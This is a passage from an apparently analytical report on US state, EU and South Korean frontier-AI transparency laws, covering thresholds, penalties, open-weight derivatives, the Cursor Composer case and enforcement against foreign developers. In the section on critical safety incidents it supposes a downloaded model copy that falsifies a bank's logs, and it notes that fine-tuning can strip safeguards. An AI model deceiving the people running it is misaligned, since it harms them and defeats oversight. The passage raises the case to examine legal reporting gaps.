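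New York and Illinois follow the same pattern. Section 1427 of New York's amending bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when "a large frontier developer" fails in its duties. Section 25 of Illinois's engrossed bill sets the same maximums, also limits them to large frontier developers, and adds a penalty for missing the annual audit. National Law Review's summary of the signed Illinois act also describes these penalties as applying to large frontier developers.

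A small laboratory that releases a frontier model without a transparency report, or conceals an incident, therefore breaks the law but risks no civil penalty under it. The duty still has some force, because companies usually want to be able to tell investors and customers that they comply, and an attorney general might try a more general statute, such as California's unfair competition law.

At least in California, employees have more power over a small laboratory than the attorney general does. The text of SB 53 in AGORA requires every frontier developer to let staff who work on safety incidents report violations of the act to the authorities. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done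 the same without the report. An engineer could therefore safely tell the state that a small laboratory had published nothing, but the state could not seek a civil penalty under the act.

Illinois also prohibits retaliation, but its bill creates no private right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

### Well-funded laboratories with little revenue

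Several laboratories have raised enough money to train a frontier model before making significant sales. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion that year and reportedly another $2 billion in April 2025. Its founders planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and released its first product, a service for fine-tuning models, that October. Reflection AI, founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight models.

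These sums are large compared with the cost of crossing the compute threshold. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier for New York's distillation clause, the compute for one training run at the threshold costs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $139 million

That is about 7 percent of $2 billion. A laboratory also has to pay for staff, experiments and failed runs, but any of the three could afford to become a frontier developer.

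None of these laboratories had released a model known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the end of 2025. If a laboratory has begun training a model that large, it is already a frontier developer, though outsiders may not know it.

A developer's duties for all of 2026 depend on its 2025 revenue, and it is very unlikely that any of the three had $500 million in revenue that year. They can therefore owe at most the lighter duties in 2026, unless a much larger company controls them. No amount of further investment would change this.

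The gap is widest for a small laboratory that does not release its models. It has no release to describe in a transparency report, and its low revenue exempts it from the summaries on internal use. A company whose stated aim is superintelligence could therefore spend years developing a highly capable system and have to report only critical safety incidents, which would give the government very little information about its work.

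### The delay built into the preceding calendar year

Companies that sell subscriptions often publish a *run rate*, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, multiplied to give a yearly figure. The laws count only what a company actually took in during the previous calendar year. For a fast-growing company the run rate can be several times larger. If revenue grows at a steady percentage rate, the year's revenue is:

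revenue = (R₁ − R₀) ÷ ln(R₁ ÷ R₀)

Here R₀ and R₁ are the run rates at the start and end of the year, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Anthropic's growth shows how much this can matter. The company reported a run rate of about $100 million at the start of 2024, about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and more than $5 billion by August 2025. If it grew steadily, its 2024 revenue would have been about $390 million, although its accounts may differ. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic might well have counted as a small developer throughout the year, even when its run rate was above $5 billion. By the time the law took effect in January 2026, the company's 2025 revenue was clearly above the threshold.

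A later company could benefit from the delay. If its revenue grew tenfold a year, it could take in just under $500 million in one year and end that year with a run rate of almost $1.3 billion. It would keep the lighter duties throughout the next year and, if growth continued, end that year with a run rate of nearly $13 billion. Few companies grow this fast, but those that do are likely to have unusually capable models.

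**Example – A model released before the heavier duties begin**

Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors and had $40 million in revenue in 2026. In May 2027 it releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and strong sales of the model bring the laboratory's revenue to $700 million that year.

The transparency report of May 2027 must give details such as the model's languages and intended uses, but it does not need to include a risk assessment. The laboratory becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2028, and must then publish a framework that covers its frontier models. Illinois gives new large frontier developers 90 days before it requires a first audit, so the requirement applies to the laboratory from March 31, 2028.

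A large frontier developer must publish risk summaries when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The laboratory therefore never has to publish them for the version it released in May 2027, even though millions of people may be using it.

### How legislators drew the line

California's early limits were based on what developers spent. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models it targeted.

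In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" only by compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on July 16, proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The bill at that stage let the attorney general change the definition by regulation. It also required the attorney general to report promptly to the Legislature if less well-resourced developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, though extending the definition to them would have taken a new law.

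By September the bill included several concessions to its opponents. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists them: the revenue threshold rose to $500 million, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the attorney general lost the power to change the definition. The bill also gained its two levels of duty. Under the July proposal, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties, whereas under the final law it must provide the basic report and incident reports. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the September changes because they escaped the heavier duties.

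The cut in penalties also affects how much the revenue threshold matters. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's training compute cost for a first offence, or about $14 million for a run at the price assumed above. SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large.

Gluck expected New York's original test to cover different companies from California's revenue test. New York's test was $100 million in total compute spending on frontier models. At $139 million per run, training a single model above the compute threshold would have brought a developer within that test, even if it had no sales. By adopting California's definitions in March 2026, New York also exempted well-funded laboratories with little revenue from the heavier duties.

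Neither the $100 million nor the $500 million figure seems to come from an estimate of risk. *Out of Control* attributes California's exemption to coalition-building, and the late changes to the bill support that explanation. In its yearly review, California's Department of Technology must at least consider whether the definition of a large frontier developer still applies to "well-resourced" developers. A laboratory with $2 billion and no customers can fall below the revenue threshold even though it is well resourced in any ordinary sense.

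The department must also consider whether outsiders can check who is covered. Revenue is hard for outsiders to check because private companies need not publish it. Under its bill, Illinois will partly fill this gap with a public list of the large frontier developers that have registered, but the list will not show why a company is missing.

### The argument over exempting small firms

Supporters of the exemption worry mainly about the cost of compliance. A company has to write a framework, test for catastrophic risk, document the results and have lawyers review them, and much of this costs about the same for a company with fifty employees as for one with five thousand. A large company can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. If a new competitor cannot, the law could protect established companies from competition and leave the public dependent on fewer suppliers. Out of Control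 accepts this argument but argues that the law's costs exceed its benefits for companies of every size.

The cost argument is weaker here than in most industries because the compute threshold already excludes almost every small business. If the heavier duties cost $3 million a year, they would seriously burden an ordinary start-up but would equal only about 2 percent of the compute bill for one training run at the threshold. Delay may be a more serious problem than expense, since testing whether a model can help with biological weapons requires specialists whom a new laboratory may struggle to hire.

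An exemption can also save officials' time. An office with a few technical staff will learn more from studying five important frameworks closely than from skimming fifty. But few companies are likely to be above the compute threshold and below the revenue threshold now, so exempting them saves little work. New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law, and could charge any newly covered companies too. Saving officials' time will become a stronger argument for the exemption if dozens of smaller developers cross the compute threshold.

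The main objection to the revenue threshold is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. *Out of Control* argues that a frontier model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". A small developer may present more risk with the same model, because it probably has fewer people to test the model and protect its weights from theft. It is also more likely to be short of money and in a hurry to release. These are reasons to want its risk assessments, which the law does not require.

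A threshold can also change how companies behave. *Out of Control* warns that firms may limit their growth to stay below one, and that large buyers may hand regulated work to smaller, exempt suppliers. Studies in other fields provide good evidence of the first effect. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of French firms just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour regulations begin to apply. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found a similar cluster of Spanish firms just below €6 million in reported revenue, above which a special unit monitors firms' taxes more closely.

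The Spanish case is more like the AI laws because its threshold is also based on revenue and also brings more scrutiny. But a cluster of firms reporting revenue just below the threshold does not prove that they stopped growing, since some may have hidden sales or moved them into another year.

AI companies probably have less reason to stay below the $500 million revenue threshold. If the heavier duties cost $3 million a year and a company earns 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, it would lose money by giving up more than $15 million in sales to avoid them. Only a company that expected revenue between $500 million and $515 million would gain by limiting its sales, and a company that doubles its sales every year passes through that range in about two weeks. Investors who paid for rapid growth would also object to limiting sales.

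Outsourcing is a more plausible way around the test. A large company could pay an independent laboratory with little revenue to train a model and then buy access to it. The affiliate rule would cover this arrangement if the large company controlled the laboratory, but not if the company were only a customer or minority investor. The laboratory would be the frontier developer and would owe the lighter duties, at least until the customer's payments raised its own revenue above $500 million.

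## Open-weight releases and the models built from them

A company covered by the state laws must report on a model when it publishes the weights, just as it would if it sold access through its own servers. When other people modify those weights, usually nobody has to report on the result. The original developer cannot see the modified copies, and the people who make them rarely use enough compute to count as frontier developers.

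### Publishing weights is a form of deployment

Under the definitions that CounselStack reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing the weights makes the model available for all four purposes. New York's amended law uses the same definition and makes no exception for open-weight models.

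The definition excludes giving a third party access when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore send unreleased weights to an outside testing group without publishing a report first. It could hardly rely on this exclusion for weights that anyone can download, because most people who download a model want to use it.

A large frontier developer must publish its risk summaries before or when it releases the weights, while a smaller frontier developer must publish only the basic product description.

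The risk summaries matter more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot take the release back. If a company that serves a model from its own computers discovers a dangerous ability after launch, it can block certain requests or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can delete its download page, but not the copies other people have made.

The state laws require the same information whether or not a developer publishes its model's weights. In its frontier AI framework, a developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights, but the laws do not expressly require it to address what others could build from published ones. A developer could test only the version it plans to release, with every safeguard in place, and report those results.

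A more informative assessment would estimate what a skilled user could get from the model after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. OpenAI trained versions of the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found them weaker than its closed o3 model. OpenAI ran these tests by choice, and the state laws would require a large developer to run such tests only if its own framework promised them.

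### What the developer can see after release

A company that runs its own model can record requests, look for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts. If it publishes the weights, it knows little about how others use them beyond the approximate number of downloads and what users choose to tell it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights that more than 270 organizations had signed by early August, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

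The definition of a critical safety incident also fits open-weight models badly. Unauthorized access to a model's weights is reportable if it results in death or injury, but downloading weights that the developer offers to everyone is not unauthorized. Deceptive behaviour is reportable only when a model deceives its frontier developer. If a downloaded copy falsified the logs of a bank that was running it, the definition would not apply, because the copy would have deceived the bank and not the developer. The same behaviour inside the developer's own laboratory might be reportable.

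The remaining two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and loss of control that causes death or injury. Both can involve a downloaded copy, but they count as incidents only after the harm has happened, and the developer may learn of it from the news. The reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never learns of it does not violate the reporting requirement. A developer could also dispute whether a heavily modified copy is still one of "its" frontier models.

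The bill published by the New York State Senate offers a partial remedy by requiring the responsible office to set up a reporting mechanism open to the public as well as developers. A company that ran into trouble with a downloaded model could then report it directly. However, the company has no duty to report, and the office can choose whether to review such reports.

### Two readings of who develops a derivative

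When Alibaba launched its Qwen3 models in April 2025, it said developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen family on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. The company's figure is now eighteen months old, and it overstates the number of substantially different models because Hugging Face counts compressed copies and small add-ons as derivatives.

Further training can teach a model a new language, improve its programming or change its manner. It can also weaken or remove the original developer's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally, as Qi and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023).

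Whether someone who makes a derivative has duties in California or New York depends on how two definitions combine. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. That count includes the original training run and any later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

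On a narrow reading, only the modifier's own compute counts. Someone who spends 10^24 operations modifying a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 has used 1 percent of the 10^26 threshold and is not a frontier developer. On a broad reading, the compute from the original run also counts, because the specification includes that run and does not state who must have carried it out. The same person would then have a total of 2.01 × 10^26 and would be a frontier developer.

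The narrow reading is more convincing. If training a frontier model were enough, the words about what the person has used would add nothing. The broad reading would also turn a student who spent $20 adjusting a frontier model into a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with legislators' wish to spare smaller companies. The reference to earlier runs still has a purpose under the narrow reading, because it prevents a company from splitting its own training into stages and counting only the last.

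But the narrow reading can leave a model above the threshold with no developer who has to report on it. Suppose one company publishes a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, and another adds 6 × 10^25 of its own. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 threshold, but each company used less than that. The broad reading would cover the second company. California's yearly review of the definitions would be a good opportunity to settle the question.

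New York's registration rules let the office act against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement, but the bill does not define "large frontier model". Only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so the clause probably does not reach people who modify or run someone else's model.

The choice between the readings makes no difference for most derivatives today. Based on the earlier estimates, the leading open-weight models seem to fall well below 10^26 operations, so a modifier who adds a little compute to one of them stays below the threshold even if the original model's compute is counted too.

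### The European exemption for open-source models

European law covers much smaller models, but eases some requirements for developers who publish them openly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which explains guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOPs and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Offering such a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, as selling access does.

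The exemption removes the documentation duties described earlier but not those on copyright and training content. A provider outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer cannot charge for it. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that a licence that is free for private users but requires businesses to pay counts as charging. So does collecting personal data in return for access, unless the developer uses the data only for security.

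The exemption does not apply if the model carries systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. From then on, it has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 seem to be close to 10^25 FLOPs, so their developers have either light duties or the full set, depending on whether the presumption applies.

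### The one-third rule

The Commission's guidelines also say when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. The test compares two amounts of compute:

modification compute > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

The law firm Freshfields explains that the ratio is a proxy for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original took, the limit becomes one third of 10^25 FLOPs for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

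The table shows how much work a modifier can do before becoming a provider under the rule. The costs are based on the same chip speed and price as the earlier estimates.

| Original model | Training compute | One third of it | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model that normally counts as general-purpose | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (estimate, pretraining only) | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | $4.4 million |
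| Model at twice the American threshold | 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | $93 million |

The more compute the original developer used, the higher the limit on the compute a modifier can use without taking on any duties. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the result is still essentially the same model, but a less reasonable measure of danger, because a modifier can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro on another 100 million tokens would take about 3 × 10^19 operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the limit for that model.

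A series of modifiers could also greatly increase a model's compute without any of them becoming a provider. If each measures the compute it adds against the model it received and adds 30 percent, four in a row would produce a model with almost three times the original compute.

The rule applies only to outside developers. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model. The original provider therefore remains responsible for its own updates, however small.

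A modifier who exceeds the one-third limit has to document only the changes and the new training data. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that anyone who exceeds it when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. Modifiers of the most capable models would therefore have the most to report, though the Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the limit. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act.

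### From Kimi K2.5 to Composer

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI-assisted code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and confirmed this after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the launch and said Cursor had used Kimi K2.5 under an authorized commercial partnership.

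According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared several base models on their knowledge of code and chose K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued the pretraining on a large body of text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks in which the model had the same tools as Cursor's customers. The report puts the finished model's results on public programming tests close to those of the best systems.

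A successor, Composer 2.5, followed in May. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that it used the same base and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and that it matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both closed models, on some programming tests at a much lower price.

Cursor has also said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, and that its own additional training made up 85 percent of the compute budget for Composer 2.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to pretrain. K2.5 is a later version, so the estimates below allow for up to twice as much.

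| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's share of the compute | About 75% | 85% |
| Cursor's compute relative to the base model's | 3 times | 5.7 times |
| Cursor's own compute (estimate) | 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Total with the base model (estimate) | 1.2 to 2.4 × 10^25 | 2 to 4 × 10^25 |

*California, New York and Illinois.* Both models appear to fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations, even if Moonshot's compute counts toward Cursor's total. Composer 2.5 would cross it on the broad reading only if K2.5 had taken 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train, two and a half times the upper estimate. On these figures, neither Moonshot nor Cursor had to publish a framework or transparency report for the models, or report incidents involving them.

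Cursor might have a second defence in California and New York, where the laws cover only foundation models, which must be designed for general output. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls Composer a specialized model, although Composer can presumably still do much of what its general-purpose base model could. If a court accepted that a specialized derivative is not a foundation model, the maker of a model specialized in breaking into computers could use the same argument, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

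Users discovered by accident which model the developer had started from. Even a covered company would not have had to disclose this, because the basic transparency report does not have to include it.

*The European Union.* Cursor trained Composer with at least three times the compute used for its base model, K2.5, which is at least nine times the limit in the one-third rule. Cursor disclosed this ratio, so the result doesn't depend on knowing K2.5's compute. If Cursor offers Composer to customers in the EU, the guidelines therefore make it the provider of a new general-purpose model, though Cursor could argue that a programming model is not general enough to qualify. The open-source exemption would not apply, because Cursor has not released Composer's weights.

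The heavier duties probably apply to Composer 2.5 as well, because Cursor's own training alone seems to have used more than 10^25 operations. For Composer 2, the answer may depend on whether the base model's compute counts. These figures are rough, because it is not clear how Cursor calculated the shares and companies may differ in how they count the large amount of compute that reinforcement learning uses to generate attempts.

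Cursor could soon face stricter disclosure requirements in the United States. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and that Cursor was training new models from scratch on SpaceX hardware. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, as OpenAI noted in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). Under the affiliate rule, SpaceX's revenue now counts toward Cursor's, so Cursor would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. It would then have to disclose far more than it did for its earlier models, even though those had already caught up with leading closed systems in its field.

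### The federal review and the open-weight letter

The federal government has also left open-weight models out of its main safety programme. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary review of advanced models before release, and on August 4 the White House presented the resulting framework to AI companies. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, the order lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit only closed models that show the most advanced cyber abilities in performance tests.

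*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and Xinhua describe an exemption for open-weight models made by US companies. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reports that Chinese open-weight models will not face testing either. The exact scope is uncertain because the reports rely on unnamed sources and, according to Hess, the White House had no plans to publish the framework. A derivative such as Composer would not benefit from the exemption because its weights are private, but its cyber abilities might not be strong enough to qualify it for review.

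The administration's public reasons concern speed and competition. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to The Straits Times. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an effort to limit security risks without losing the technological race to China. It also notes that open models are not yet as capable as the best American closed models, which would be a practical reason to test the closed ones first.

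The open-weight letter appeared on July 24, less than two weeks before the exemption. It launched with 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). By August 3, the published list included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

The letter argues that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. On security, it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that the developer of a closed model might miss or hide. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying of closed models.

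Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) notes in *Fortune* that wider use of open-weight models would increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models. His company also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models.

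The letter's arguments are strongest against a ban and weaker against a duty to disclose test results before release, which would leave developers free to publish the weights. Outsiders can run their own tests on public weights, but they cannot learn from the weights what the developer already knew or which risks it never examined.

In *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), Derek Slater argues that obligations should reflect what an actor knows and controls, and that developers should not have to monitor everything others do with their work. He cites a California law that required operating systems to collect users' ages. After volunteer projects objected that many of them had no user accounts, legislators excluded systems whose licences let anyone copy, redistribute and modify them.

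By this standard, a law could reasonably require an open-weight developer to assess its model before release, when the developer still has both the weights and its test results, but not to track every copy of the model. The federal exemption therefore removes review at the stage where the developer has the most control.

The risk from the exemption depends on how far open-weight models trail the closed models that the government tests, since a longer gap gives officials more time to prepare. Xinhua reports that officials might later review an exempt open-weight model if it made a breakthrough in capability. If the developer had already published the weights, the review could not prevent anyone from using the model, though its findings could still be useful to defenders.

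## Developers based abroad

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, and the transparency laws do not exempt a developer for being foreign. Whether a foreign developer has to disclose anything depends on whether the law's wording covers it, whether it passes the thresholds and whether officials can make it comply. The wording usually covers foreign developers, but most of them are currently below the compute threshold in the American laws. One that exceeded it could probably ignore an American state with little consequence.

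### Whom the wording reaches

The definitions in SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces them, set no geographical limit and cover any "person" who has trained a frontier model. DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), a law firm's comparison of that act with SB 53, notes that SB 53 has no specific language on developer activity within California. Read literally, SB 53 would cover a company in Paris that had never offered its model to a Californian. A court would probably not go that far, because California's courts presume that a statute does not apply to conduct outside the state unless legislators clearly intended it to. A foreign developer will most likely have to comply if it makes its model available to people in California.

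New York's amended law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. If a hospital in Buffalo downloads an open-weight Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the model is operating in New York, even though its developer has done nothing there and may not know the model is used there.

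New York's law also defines "person", a term missing from SB 53's list of definitions. It covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organizations, so a foreign ministry that trained its own model would have no duties under the law. It is less clear whether the definition covers a public research body such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon open-weight models. A court might well treat a state-owned company as covered, since it is still a company.

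The European Union's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A provider based outside the EU must first appoint, in writing, an authorized representative within it. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office. If the provider breaks the law, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

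The open-source exemption removes the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, except for models with systemic risk. For a model trained with close to 10^25 FLOPs, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the presumption of systemic risk therefore also determines whether the developer must appoint one.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs, although under the implementing decree they also depend on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A company with a system above the threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare to handle safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but it does not have to publish them.

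A foreign AI company without an address in South Korea must also appoint a domestic agent if it meets any one of three conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- sales of AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year.

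The agent submits the safety results on the company's behalf, and the law treats the agent's violations as the company's own. However, the maximum fine for failing to appoint an agent is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

| | Foreign developers within the wording | Local representative | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any, on a literal reading | None | $1 million per violation |
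| New York | Those whose models are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | None; large developers name three contacts, who may be abroad | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| European Union | Those that place a model on the EU market | Required, unless the model is open-source and carries no systemic risk | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
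| South Korea | Those whose conduct affects the Korean market or users | Required above the revenue or user limits | 30 million won |

New York also penalizes large frontier developers that operate in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The penalty is up to $1,000 per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

### The constitutional limit on state laws

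The United States Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts have inferred from this power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause because it applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state generally may not favour its own businesses over outsiders. A court can also strike down a law that treats local and outside businesses alike if the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefit.

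SB 53 gives Californian companies no advantage, so a challenger would have to argue that the state is regulating conduct that takes place elsewhere. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. By analogy, California can probably require a developer to publish a safety framework before it offers a model to Californians. The analogy does not extend to a developer with no users in the state.

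According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's territorial clause may give its law a better chance of surviving such a challenge. Both laws also have severability clauses, which preserve the rest of the statute if a court strikes down one part. If a court ruled that California could not apply SB 53 to distant developers, the state could therefore still enforce it against the companies in San Francisco.

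States have less freedom to regulate when foreign relations are involved. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down another California disclosure law, which required insurers doing business in the state to reveal policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law was meant to help Holocaust survivors claim unpaid insurance, but five of the nine justices found that it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. A Chinese laboratory could make a similar argument against SB 53 now that the United States is negotiating with China over AI incidents. Its case would be weaker because those talks have produced no policy that publishing a safety framework would obviously contradict.

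### The thresholds usually decide the matter first

Few foreign developers need these constitutional arguments yet. The leading Chinese open-weight models were probably trained with well under 10^26 operations, so the frontier duties in all three American states and the safety duties in South Korea would not apply to their developers. The Korean threshold also seems to exempt A.X K2, a model from South Korea's own national project.

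If a Chinese company did cross the American threshold, its worldwide revenue would count, so Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent would immediately become a large frontier developer. A Chinese start-up with modest sales would have only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty.

Because the EU's threshold is lower, its law is the only one of these whose heavier duties plausibly apply to Chinese laboratories now. But the Commission may need a laboratory's own records to show that its model passed the threshold.

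### Who could be ordered to do what

Even when a transparency law applies to a foreign developer, officials need someone they can enforce it against. A developer that sells subscriptions has customers, payments and often an office in the jurisdiction, while one that only publishes weights may have none of these.

**Example – A Chinese model on an American repository**

Suppose that in March 2027 a Chinese company with $2 billion in revenue uses an American repository to publish the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company publishes no safety framework or risk summaries. A New York bank downloads the model, an American cloud company offers it to customers, and a Californian start-up modifies it slightly.

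The developer has broken the law in New York and probably in California, and either state's attorney general can sue. Unless the company has an American subsidiary that can accept the court papers, the papers have to go through China's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. The attorney general must then convince a court that the company has a sufficient connection with the state. Offering the same download worldwide is a weaker connection than selling to the state's residents.

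If the company ignores the case, the court can rule against it in its absence. The state can then collect the penalty from any property the company has in the United States. It would almost certainly fail to collect in China, because courts rarely enforce another country's penalties.

The repository, the cloud company and the bank have no duties regarding the model because they did not train it. Officials could ask the repository to take the model down, but neither state law lets them order it to do so. The start-up has no duties either, because its own compute is far below the threshold.

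The outcome depends heavily on what the company stands to lose. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and a cloud business with American customers, so it could hardly ignore a judgment. A laboratory that earns its money in China could treat a $1 million penalty as a reason to avoid opening an American office.

The European Commission has stronger powers and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Withdrawing an open-weight model could end official downloads in Europe, but it could not stop people from using existing copies.

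Earlier European cases involving DeepSeek suggest that regulators have more success regulating services than model weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority restricted its chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. By December the company was negotiating with Italy's competition authority over whether it warned users clearly enough about false answers. The commitments that ended the case included a permanent warning in Italian and work to reduce such errors, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

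In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app. According to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată din magazinele Apple*, which relays a Reuters report, DeepSeek did neither, and the commissioner turned to Apple and Google, which control what most people can install on their phones.

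Both regulators could act because DeepSeek ran a consumer app. The Italian commitments also show that such cases can require little disclosure, since a company can add a warning banner without disclosing any test results. A developer can release a model's weights without an app store, and can host them just as easily in a repository in another country.

### The Commission's requests to Chinese companies

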